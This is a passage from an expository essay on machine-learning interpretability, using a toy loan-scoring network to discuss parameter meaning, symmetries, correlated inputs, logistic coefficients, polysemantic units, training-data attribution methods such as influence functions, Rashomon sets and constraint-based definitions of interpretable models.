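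Engineering can also make inputs more meaningful. Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, predicted readmission or death after a hospital stay from American insurance claims. They grouped the raw billing codes into clinical categories and counted them. These counts were among the 1,072 numbers describing each stay. They then turned the numbers into 3,143 yes-or-no inputs, each recording whether a number passes a threshold, partly to put all the weights on the same scale. A weight's size depends on the units of its input. Recording income in thousands instead of tens of thousands would change income's weight in the loan score from 0.5 to 0.05 without making income any less important. Yes-or-no inputs avoid this problem, although 3,143 weights are far too many for a person to take in.

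Image classifiers satisfy the condition, but that doesn't help much. Each input is the brightness of one pixel, which anyone can understand but which is almost no evidence about whether a picture contains a dog. If anything in such a model has a useful meaning, it is more likely to be something the network computes from many pixels.

### Effects that depend on the other inputs

In the loan network, no single number gives the effect of a missed payment on the score. At an income of 70,000, the first missed payment lowers the score by 2 points and the second lowers it by another 4. If that were the only variation, the lender could publish a short table with a different deduction for each missed payment, as with an additive model.

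But the table would be wrong for anyone with a different income. At an income of 10,000, the first missed payment subtracts only 1 point and the second only 2. This is because the weight of −2 on missed payments inside h1 has an effect only while h1 is above zero, which requires an income of more than 20,000 per missed payment.

Taken literally, the condition also excludes the loan tree, because the tree's income threshold decides the outcome only for applicants with fewer than three missed payments. Trees are one of Lipton's examples of decomposable models, so the condition must be too strict. A natural fix is to let a parameter's effect depend on other inputs, as long as a person can explain how.

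The loan network then meets the repaired condition too. Here h1 is the income left over after setting aside 20,000 for each missed payment, with a minimum of zero, and h2 is the number of missed payments after the first. The lender awards 1 point for each 10,000 left over, deducts 2 points for each missed payment after the first, and deducts half a point from everyone, which is a policy a bank manager could have written. But a network with thousands of units would need thousands of such clauses, many of them about the results of other clauses, so size is again a problem under the repaired condition.

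Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure this kind of understanding with an online quiz. Each of 334 respondents answered eight questions about randomly generated formulas. Four questions were about simulatability, and four were about decomposability. For the decomposability questions, respondents had to say how a formula behaves as one variable varies over a range while the others stay fixed, for instance whether its value ever becomes negative.

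The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts people's success, weighted by their confidence, from the shape of the formula. It starts at 79.1% and subtracts 0.2 for every variable, constant or operation. It subtracts a further 0.5 for each operation and 3.4 more if the operation goes beyond arithmetic, as a sine does. The largest penalty, 4.5, is for applying one non-arithmetic operation to the result of another. This suggests that people would do poorly with deep networks, which consist largely of nested non-linear steps.

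The equation accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. It also doesn't measure decomposability alone, because Virgolin and colleagues pooled the answers to both kinds of question. The variables had no meaning outside the formula. The quiz tested whether people could reason about a formula's behaviour, which they might do well without finding any of its parts meaningful.

### Different weights, same predictions

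The loan network's weights are not identifiable. Suppose we double the weights into h1, so that the unit computes max(0, 2·x1 − 4·x2), and halve its weight in the score from 1 to 0.5. For the applicant at (7, 2), h1 is now 6 instead of 3, but it still contributes 3 points, and the score is still 0.5. No other applicant's score changes either, because max(0, 2z) is always twice max(0, z). Any other positive factor would also work, so the weight on income in h1 could be 1, 2 or 1,000.

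Swapping the two units, along with their weights in the score, also leaves every prediction the same. After the swap, h1 is max(0, x2 − 1) and h2 is max(0, x1 − 2·x2), so the weight on income in h1 is now 0.

A symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the mapping unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of common networks. All ordinary ReLU networks have the two in the example, reordering the units of a layer and rescaling a unit by a positive factor. Networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, also allow reordering, but they allow changing a unit's sign instead of rescaling it. One layer of 1,000 ReLU units has about 4 × 10^2567 possible orders, and each order leaves 1,000 scale factors free.

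A harder problem is whether other symmetries exist. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, solves it for networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output). For almost all parameter values, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries. A network with a single output is certain to be in this class if it meets three requirements:

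- Every unit has a non-zero weight in the output.
- No unit's incoming weights and constant are a multiple of another unit's.
- If each unit's incoming weights are multiplied by its output weight, no selection of the resulting lists adds up to zero, even after reversing the signs of some of them.

The loan network meets all three requirements. The lists in the last requirement are (1, −2) for h1 and (0, −2) for h2, and neither their sum nor their difference is (0, 0). So the mapping fixes the network's nine parameters except for the order of the units and one scale factor for each unit.

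Networks that fail the last requirement can have a stranger symmetry, which comes from the identity max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Ramakrishnan gives this pair of three-unit networks:

- max(0, x1 + x2 − 2) + max(0, −x1 − 1) + max(0, −x2 − 1) − 6
- max(0, −x1 − x2 + 2) + max(0, x1 + 1) + max(0, x2 + 1) − 10

Both networks give the same output for every input, such as −6 at (0, 0) and −5 at (3, 0), but every non-zero weight inside the units has the opposite sign. Someone reading the first network would conclude that its first unit detects a high total of x1 and x2, while someone reading the second would conclude that its first unit detects a low total.

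Deeper networks are less well understood. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of parameter values with no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. They also construct regions where further redundancy remains even though no unit can be removed, so the theorem doesn't establish which kind of region training will reach. Zhao and colleagues report experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which extra symmetries became less likely as networks got wider and more likely as they got deeper. Some of these symmetries span at least three layers, according to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), so checking one layer at a time would miss them.

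Language models have much looser symmetries in their attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. A head compares tokens using two grids of weights, the query and key matrices, but only their product affects the comparison. Zhao and colleagues show that one matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other is adjusted to cancel the change. This can blend all the columns of the query matrix, whereas a ReLU layer allows only reordering and rescaling. For a head of width 128, the invertible matrix has 16,384 free entries, so a single entry of the query matrix can't mean much on its own.

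### What the symmetries leave unchanged

A parameter that is not identifiable can still have an interpretation in terms of the subject matter, and the reverse is also possible. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues, 2021) says that the parameters of black-box models are not identifiable and have no such interpretation, as if the two faults went together. It comes close to saying that the weights of a neural network are meaningless.

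Rescaling does little harm, because it leaves some quantities unchanged. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves in general that one of these is the product of the weights along a path through the network. In the loan network, the path from income through h1 to the score has the product 1 × 1 = 1 before the doubling and 2 × 0.5 = 1 after it. The path from missed payments through h1 has the product −2 both times. These products are the points per 10,000 of income and per missed payment in the bank manager's version of the policy, so they kept their meaning while the individual weights changed. Rescaling also leaves the product of the query and key matrices in an attention head unchanged. Researchers can also fix the scale by convention, for example by requiring every unit's output weight to be 1 or −1. A weight can then have a meaning relative to that scale, just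 as a price has a meaning whether it is given in pounds or in pence.

The linear score needs the same allowance. If the lender reveals only its decisions, then −2 + x1 − 2·x2 is the same mapping as −1 + 0.5·x1 − x2, because both give the same decision for every applicant. The claim that a missed payment lowers the score by 1 point is then no longer identifiable, although the claim that it cancels out 20,000 of income still is. It would be odd to call the linear model a black box because of this, so strict identifiability can't be necessary for a parameter to have a meaning.

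Identifiability is also not sufficient for a parameter to have a meaning. A one-layer network with random weights will almost certainly meet Ramakrishnan's requirements. When it does, its weights are as identifiable as the loan network's, even though they don't describe anything.

Aboutaleb and colleagues are more convincing about how meaningful parameters help researchers find errors. In a model of demand, a positive coefficient on cost is a sign that something is wrong, because people rarely buy more of a thing when its price goes up. Aboutaleb and colleagues argue that the parameters of a black box don't reveal errors in this way. The loan network partly supports this. Missed payments have a weight of +1 in h2, which looks like a mistake if one checks only that sign, but the score then multiplies h2 by −2, so the path product has the expected sign. Checking path products is practical for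 a network this small, but a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units has 10^30 paths from each input to the output.

### Correlated inputs and changes of sign

A mapping can determine a parameter even when the training data do not. Chang and colleagues write that a regression coefficient has an "unequivocal" interpretation as the expected change in the outcome when one input increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. But the data may contain no cases in which one input changes while the others stay fixed.

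Suppose the lender rates how well each past loan went and fits a linear score to the ratings. The records cover three borrowers, at (6, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 2), with ratings of 2, 0 and −2. Each of the following scores reproduces all three ratings exactly.

| Fitted score | Effect of one missed payment | Score for (7, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 2·x2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 + 0.5·x1 − x2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −4 + x1 | 0 | 3 |
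| −7 + 1.5·x1 + x2 | +1 | 5.5 |

In these records, each additional missed payment comes with exactly 20,000 less income, so the effects of the two can't be separated using this data. In the last score, a missed payment counts in the applicant's favour.

Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation causes nearly the same trouble. If a fourth borrower is added at (4.2, 1) with a loan rating of 0.1, the only score that fits all four borrowers is the original one, in which a missed payment subtracts 1 point. If the rating is 0.3, the only score that fits is the last one in the table, in which a missed payment adds 1 point. A difference of 0.2 in a single rating reverses the sign of the coefficient. The fit is perfect in both cases, so the lender could not detect the problem from the model's errors.

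Chang and colleagues' definition holds for all of these models. In the last one, an extra missed payment raises the score by 1 point if income stays the same, but the lender can't treat that coefficient as a fact about borrowers. In Chang and colleagues' own hospital model, "fixing the other predictors" sometimes describes an impossible patient, because the inputs include several thresholds for the same quantity and nobody can drop below the lower threshold while staying above the higher one.

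More data would eventually settle the sign in the loan example, but not in Lipton's example of flu vaccination. There, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has indicators for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 older people are vaccinated, and the risk of flu is 20% with the vaccine and 25% without it. Among 1,000 younger people, 200 are vaccinated, and the risks are 5% and 10%. Vaccinated people have a risk 5 percentage points lower in each group. But across both groups, their risk is 17%, compared with 13% for unvaccinated people, because most vaccinated people are older. A linear model gives vaccination a coefficient of +4 percentage points if it leaves out age and −5 points if it includes age.

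Both coefficients are calculated correctly. The first would suit an insurer who knows only whether a customer has been vaccinated, and the second is closer to what a patient needs when deciding whether to get the vaccine. So even if a weight meets every condition inside a model (a meaningful input, a constant effect and a unique value), its meaning outside the model can still depend on which other columns someone chose to include.

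### Logistic regression

Logistic regression raises a problem even for people who care only about the model. It converts its linear score z into the probability 1/(1 + e^−z). The score is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Adding 1 to the score therefore multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

Suppose the lender uses the linear loan score in this way to estimate the probability of repayment. The applicant at (7, 2) scores 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. A third missed payment lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. An applicant with an income of 100,000 and no missed payments scores 4, which corresponds to 98%, and a first missed payment lowers this only to 95%. The same weight therefore lowers the probability by about 24 percentage points for one applicant and about 3 for the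 other. A missed payment always lowers the score by 1 point, but its effect on the probability depends on the applicant's income, so the model fails the condition that made the linear score seem clear.

In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) object to publishing the weights of logistic models as explanations. In their example, Alice has a 10% risk of some bad outcome and Bob has a 25% risk. Both learn that one input has a coefficient of 1.61, so a one-unit increase multiplies the odds by 5. That increase raises Alice's odds from 0.111 to 0.556 and her risk to about 36%, while Bob's risk rises to 62.5%. If the model treats 50% or more as high risk, only Bob becomes high risk, though both received the same explanation and neither could easily have seen this from the coefficient.

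The proposed remedy replaces the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, which amounts to dividing every coefficient by about 5.2. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so a one-unit increase in its variable adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk until it reaches 100%.

To compare the two versions, Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase, and analysed 36 responses. After three practice examples, participants saw six pairs of two-input models, each with a logistic regression and its straight-line version. They saw the coefficients, an input and the resulting outputs, and had to say how a change in one input would affect each output.

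Participants did only slightly better with the straight-line models than with the logistic ones at saying whether the output would rise or fall, which usually requires just the sign of a coefficient. The gap was much wider when they had to choose the approximate size of the change from four options. Their success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the straight-line models (95% confidence interval), and their most common answer for the logistic models was "don't know". Even so, when asked which type was easiest to use, most people said neither.

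The participants did not know which kind of model they were seeing. That weakens the claim that experts can't use logistic coefficients, because an expert who knew the formula could have worked out the answer. The results are better evidence that people read a coefficient as a constant effect unless told otherwise. The sample was also small and came from one company.

The straight-line version makes the coefficients easier to read by using a cruder mapping. On public credit and bankruptcy datasets, it ranked risky cases above safe ones almost as well as the original. But it rounds risks below about 7% to 0% and risks above about 93% to 100%. On data from the lending platform Lending Club, this happened to around 80% of predictions in some models.

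### Units that respond to several unrelated things

The hidden units of a deep network have no labels. To find out what a unit means, researchers usually look at the inputs that produce its highest values, but these inputs can be an odd mix. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Dreyer and colleagues of the image classifier ResNet50. One unit near the end of the network responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

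Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that studies have repeatedly found them in large numbers. A weight attached to the lipstick unit has no obvious meaning, because the value it multiplies can mean several things.

A network can store a concept as a pattern across units instead of giving it a unit of its own. For example, lipstick might raise two units by 1 each, while wild boars raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1. The first unit responds to both concepts, but the sum of the two units responds only to lipstick and their difference only to wild boars, so the network keeps the concepts separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the architecture determines the units, while training determines the directions that carry meaning, which need not align with individual units.

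The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns of unit values. Two units can hold three concepts if the patterns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read off a concept, a later layer multiplies the units' values by the matching pattern, adds the results and applies ReLU. If only one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are 0. If the first two are present together, each has a reading of only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, and only if the network can tolerate some interference.

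*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites small trained networks, built by Elhage and colleagues, as proof that superposition occurs at least sometimes. It is still unclear whether superposition explains most polysemantic units in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats it as a hypothesis, partly because such units can have other causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists some of them. In the lipstick example, a simple rotation was enough to make units polysemantic even though there was no shortage of units, and polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

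Some of the evidence may also be an artefact of language. A unit in a language model that responds to both river banks and financial banks may look polysemantic only because it responds to the word "bank" before the model has determined which sense applies. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that most of the units shared between two senses of a word are of this kind, and that only a small remainder combine unrelated concepts. That result concerns words with several senses, so it doesn't explain the example of the lipstick and the wild boars.

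Polysemantic units also show that an identifiable parameter need not have a single meaning. Rotating the values in a ReLU layer generally changes the mapping, unlike reordering or rescaling them, so individual units have a special status. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that such non-linear functions only somewhat encourage networks to concentrate meaning in single units. The mapping can therefore determine a unit's weights as firmly as it does those of the loan network, even if the unit responds to clocks, birds and padlocks. This is why methods that try to split a network into meaningful parts often look for directions across many units.

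## Tracing parameters back to the training data

Even the weight attached to the lipstick unit got its value through repeated adjustments during training on particular images. Someone who cannot say what a parameter means might still be able to identify the data and procedure that produced it.

Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns how training produces a model's parameters. Lipton says that people understand how a linear model's error varies with its parameters and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. That would reassure a lender whose software refits its score every month with nobody supervising it. Deep learning's training methods work well, but Lipton says that researchers don't understand how these methods work and can't guarantee in advance that they will succeed on a new problem.

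### One term for two algorithms

Creel remarks that a learning system contains two algorithms, a learning algorithm and the algorithm it produces. For the linear loan score, these are the fitting procedure and the three-term formula. Lipton's term applies to the learning algorithm, but several later surveys apply it to the algorithm produced.

Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model generates its output. Their example is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the same answer as the most similar stored case. Yet they exclude neural networks partly because training can only approximate a solution, which is a fact about the learning algorithm. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence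 (XAI)*, also shift from the model's procedure to the learning algorithm when they define transparency by the process that leads from input to output but support the definition with Lipton's point about the error of linear models. They also claim that every simulatable model is algorithmically transparent. That is false in Lipton's sense, since anyone can work through the loan network in 15 operations no matter how its nine parameters were obtained.

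By 2026, the second meaning had displaced Lipton's own example. Billa et al. define algorithmic transparency as an open mathematical process from input to output, and they assign one main kind of transparency to each method they compare. They assign the algorithmic kind to nearest neighbours and decomposability to linear regression. Readers of recent papers therefore have to check which algorithm the term refers to. Nearest neighbours qualifies under both meanings because its training consists of storing the data. If a lender bases each decision on the three most similar past loans, it can name the loans behind any refusal, and deleting any other loan would not change that refusal.

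### Least squares with four borrowers

Ordinary least squares is the standard way to fit a linear model, and its parameters are about as easy to trace back to the training data as any. Suppose a lender has rated four past loans and wants to predict the rating from the number of missed payments alone. The borrowers missed 0, 1, 2 and 3 payments, and the loans were rated 3, 3, 1 and −3.

The lender fits the score a + b·x, where x is the number of missed payments, by choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. At the minimum, a tiny change to either number leaves the sum unchanged, so the errors must add up to zero, and so must the errors multiplied by x. For these borrowers, the two conditions are 4a + 6b = 4 and 6a + 14b = −4. The only solution is a = 4 and b = −2, so each missed payment lowers the predicted rating by 2 points.

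For n borrowers with ratings y, the same steps give

b = (n·Σxy − Σx·Σy) / (n·Σx² − (Σx)²),

where Σ means a sum over all borrowers. With any number of inputs, the formula is θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X has one row per borrower and y lists the ratings. The solution is unique unless the formula divides by zero, which happens here only if all borrowers missed the same number of payments. With several inputs, it happens when one input is an exact combination of the others. The three borrowers whose income fell by 20,000 with each missed payment were such a case, and four different scores fitted them perfectly. Lipton's claim about unique solutions needs this proviso.

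The formula also gives each borrower's contribution to the slope. For these values of x, the slope b is −0.3 times the first rating, −0.1 times the second, +0.1 times the third and +0.3 times the fourth. The sum is −0.9 − 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −2, so the first and fourth borrowers account for nine tenths of the penalty.

Removing a borrower is just as easy, because the formula uses the data only through the totals n = 4, Σx = 6, Σx² = 14, Σy = 4 and Σxy = −4. Subtracting the last borrower from each total leaves 3, 3, 5, 7 and 5, and the slope becomes (15 − 21)/(15 − 9) = −1. A fresh fit to the other three borrowers would give exactly the same slope, but the lender can compute it this way even after losing those three borrowers' records. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) uses the same property to delete data exactly from a special kind of network, one stage of which depends on the data only through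 two sums.

### Why deep networks are different

The training error of an ordinary deep network has many low points, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting values of the parameters. Some differ only in the order or scaling of units and give identical predictions, but others correspond to different mappings. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, note that different starting values can lead to very different parameters with about the same error.

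The order of the data also affects the parameters, because training usually adjusts them after each small batch of records. For example, if a model has a single parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record in turn, it ends at 2 when the records are 4 and then 2, but at 2.5 when they are 2 and then 4. Least squares gives the average, 3, in either order. With many passes and ever smaller steps, this model would also settle at 3, but there is no comparable guarantee for the deep networks that people use.

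If the same data can produce different models, the data alone cannot explain why a lender ended up with a particular one. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the variation between models trained on the same data "fundamentally unattributable to data". They hold the starting values and the data order fixed, which makes the parameters an exact function of the training data. Anyone with the data, the code and the random seed (the number that determines the random choices) could then in principle recompute every weight. But the trace of that computation would be even longer than a printout of a trillion multiplications. It would be more useful to know how the model would have differed without a particular record, though finding out directly takes a new training run for each record.

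### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from robust statistics, which studies how much a few data points can distort a result. The calculation has five steps:

1. Give every record a weight in the average training error, and imagine raising the weight of one record z by a tiny amount ε.
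2. Find the gradient ∇L(z), which lists how the error on z changes with each parameter. Extra weight on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction.
3. Multiply by the inverse of the Hessian H, a grid of numbers that describes how steeply the average error curves. The parameters move furthest where the error is flat, because the other records resist least there. The shift per unit of ε is −H⁻¹∇L(z).
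4. To estimate the effect of removing z, set ε to −1/n.
5. To get the effect on one prediction, multiply the shift by the gradient of the error on that prediction.

The first four steps give these estimates for the four borrowers, whose original slope is −2:

| Borrower removed | Estimated slope | Exact slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 missed payments | −2.3 | −3 |
| 1 missed payment | −1.9 | −1.86 |
| 2 missed payments | −2.1 | −2.14 |
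| 3 missed payments | −1.7 | −1 |

The estimated changes all have the right sign but are much too small for the two end borrowers, because the method treats the curvature as fixed, although removing a record changes it. In least squares, the exact change is the estimated change divided by 1 − h, where h is the record's leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. Leverage is 0.7 for the end borrowers and 0.3 for the middle two. With thousands of borrowers and one input, leverage would be close to zero for almost all of them, and the estimates would be nearly exact.

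The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error. Koh and Liang first checked a case that meets this assumption, a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. For each of the 500 most influential of its 55,000 training images, they retrained the model without that image, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They also reported success with a small image network, but there they resumed training from the finished parameters instead of starting afresh, so the check did not cover the effect of different starting values.

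Basu and colleagues found that this success did not carry over to many other networks. They measured how well the estimates ranked training records, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. For a tiny network trained on iris flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 if training penalised large weights and 0.51 if it didn't. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought the cause was still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

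### Data attribution in 2025 and 2026

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the exact rate at which a prediction would change as a training record gains or loses weight, without using the bowl-shaped approximation. With all the randomness fixed, it works backward from a finished prediction through every training update, adding up how much each update depended on each record's weight.

To test MAGIC, they retrained models without random sets of records and compared the resulting errors with the predicted ones. For an image classifier with 1% of its data removed, the average rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC again on a similar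 image classifier and got 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5%. On a language model with 92 million parameters, it scored above 0.99 in both cases.

So data attribution can work almost perfectly on a neural network, which few people would have expected from the results of 2020. But the conditions are demanding. Each prediction needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. When Chen and colleagues covered 500 predictions with only 50 passes, the best correlation with 1% of the training data removed fell to 0.34 for images and 0.39 for text. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of records have steady effects, and many standard training set-ups don't meet this condition. Both language-model results concern fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network, so they don't cover most of the training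 that produced its parameters.

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects to a more basic assumption, that the effect of removing a group of records is the sum of their separate effects. The assumption fails even for the four borrowers. Removing the first changes the slope by −1 and removing the second changes it by +0.14, so the predicted slope without either is −2.86, but the true slope is −4. The assumption is least harmful when a few records are removed at random, but an artist who asks whether a model copied her work is asking about a group of closely related records. Gunn's own scheme includes the interactions between records. Gunn proves that extra computation can make the scheme's error as small as desired, provided that the model's output is not too sensitive to changes in the data. So far Gunn has checked that condition only in small experiments with a minimal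 language model.

Researchers still rely on approximate influence functions for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model twice, once with and once without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or support a certain fact. They then took cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right and checked whether the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

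For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. Many of the other sentences were still indirectly relevant. The models' knowledge of a fact also may not come from a small set of sentences, since removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

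Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, come closest to tracing particular parameters. They looked for the training samples that most influenced induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, these heads make B more likely after the next A. The most influential samples were full of repetition, such as LaTeX and XML code. Deleting these samples, which were at most 10% of the data, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating random samples had no such effect. But the heads eventually became about equally strong either way, and Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the heads' final form is a "collective property" of the training data. If so, those weights came from most of the corpus, and a list of influential samples can explain only when the heads formed.

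Attribution methods can also disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. This is a real danger in a dispute like the artist's, but not in the example of the four borrowers, because anyone can redo the sums.

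### The Rashomon set

Least squares has one best solution, but a lender may have no good reason to insist on it. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman brought it into the field in 2001.

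The borrowers with perfectly correlated incomes and missed payments show how varied such a set can be. Adding a fourth borrower with an income of 42,000, one missed payment and a rating of 0.2 makes −4 + x1, which ignores missed payments, the unique best score. Two of the other scores from that example, −1 + 0.5·x1 − x2 and −7 + 1.5·x1 + x2, still fit the first three borrowers perfectly and miss the fourth by only 0.1. All three scores are in the Rashomon set for any tolerance that allows an error of that size, although only −1 + 0.5·x1 − x2 counts a missed payment against the applicant. For an applicant with an income of 50,000 and three missed payments, that score gives −1.5 and refuses the loan, while −4 + x1 gives 1 and −7 + 1.5·x1 + x2 gives 3.5, so both approve it.

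Each of these scores is simulatable, and each coefficient has a clear meaning within its own model. But the records barely support choosing one score over the others. The refused applicant could get a complete and correct explanation of the decision without learning that another score, which fits the records nearly as well, would have reversed it. Deep networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because different random seeds can select different models from the set.

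Rudin is more optimistic. If many different models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read, so a lender may not have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. That seems right, but it only helps the lender find a readable model, not choose between readable models that disagree.

### Whether an interpretable model needs a traceable origin

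Koh and Liang complain that most explanations use the model to explain a prediction but leave out where the model came from. Someone who reads the score 4 − 2·x learns that a missed payment lowers the score by 2 points, but not that deleting a single loan from the training data would halve that penalty. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that explanation is the distinctive use of data attribution. On this view, someone who can read a parameter but can't trace it to the training data only partly understands it.

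The main argument against requiring parameters to be traceable to training data is that some of the most readable models were never trained on any. A bank manager can write a loan policy from experience, and if it is short, an applicant can follow every step and dispute any of them. Experts also designed COMPAS without machine learning. Traceability isn't enough to make a model interpretable either. Least squares on 3,000 anonymous columns has an exact formula for its coefficients, and the effect of deleting a training example can be calculated exactly, but nobody could say what the coefficients mean.

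Most writers use "interpretable" to describe the finished function, and in that sense the second argument seems decisive. A parameter's origin matters more to whether it is justified. A lender that has lost its loan records can still explain exactly how it applies the 2-point penalty, but it can no longer show why the penalty should be 2 points rather than 1.

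## Definitions that restrict the form of the model

Under some definitions, a model is interpretable if it obeys a stated list of constraints, whether or not anyone can give each parameter a meaning or trace it back to the data. For example, before looking at any loan records, a lender might decide to accept only a decision tree with at most three questions, or only a score that a missed payment can never raise.

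Rudin defends a version of this view. She observes that interpretable models usually have a restricted form, which either makes them useful to someone or builds in knowledge of the field, such as a law of physics. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys a "domain-specific set of constraints" so that people can more easily understand the model, its predictions or the data. They write the search for such a model as an optimisation problem:

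minimise (1/n)·Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C·InterpretabilityPenalty(f) over all f in F, subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f).

Here F is the family of models under consideration, such as all decision trees, and the loss measures how badly f does on training record zᵢ. A constraint is a condition that the model must satisfy. A penalty allows a more complicated model if it reduces the error enough, and the number C sets how much is enough.

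### The price of one more question

For trees and rule lists, Rudin uses a simple version of the problem, which minimises the share of training records the model gets wrong plus λ times the model's size. The number λ (lambda) is the extra error the lender would accept to make the model one condition smaller. The invented error rates below are for the best trees with up to three questions.

| Questions | Error on past loans | Total if λ = 0.001 | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.05 |
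|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.225 |

With the same records, the lender would choose three questions if λ is 0.001, two if it is 0.01 and one if it is 0.05.

Finding the minimum can be very hard because the number of possible trees or rule lists grows quickly with the number of inputs. Still, a program called CORELS solved one such problem exactly in under a minute, producing the three-rule model of arrests in Broward County. It used theorems to rule out most candidates without checking them. The points score based on five facts about age and prior arrests came from a similar search, which allowed only whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and penalized every nonzero weight.

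### Sparsity, monotonicity and additivity

A sparse model uses few inputs, terms or rules. Rudin justifies sparsity by saying that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two.

A model is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, either never lowers the output or never raises it. All three loan models are monotonic in both inputs. Requiring a particular direction can also rule out some models in a Rashomon set. Three scores fitted the four borrowers almost equally well, but one of them, −7 + 1.5·x1 + x2, rises with the number of missed payments. A lender that requires missed payments never to raise the score can discard it. The other two, −4 + x1 and −1 + 0.5·x1 − x2, meet the requirement but still give different results for the applicant with an income of 50,000 and three missed payments.

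An additive model's score is a sum of separate functions, each of one input. The linear score is additive. The loan network is not, because the effect of a missed payment on its score depends on income. The tree is not written as a sum, but an additive score reproduces its decisions exactly. It gives one point for an income of at least 30,000 and one for fewer than three missed payments, and approves anyone with two points. Whether a mapping meets a constraint on form can therefore depend on how it is written.

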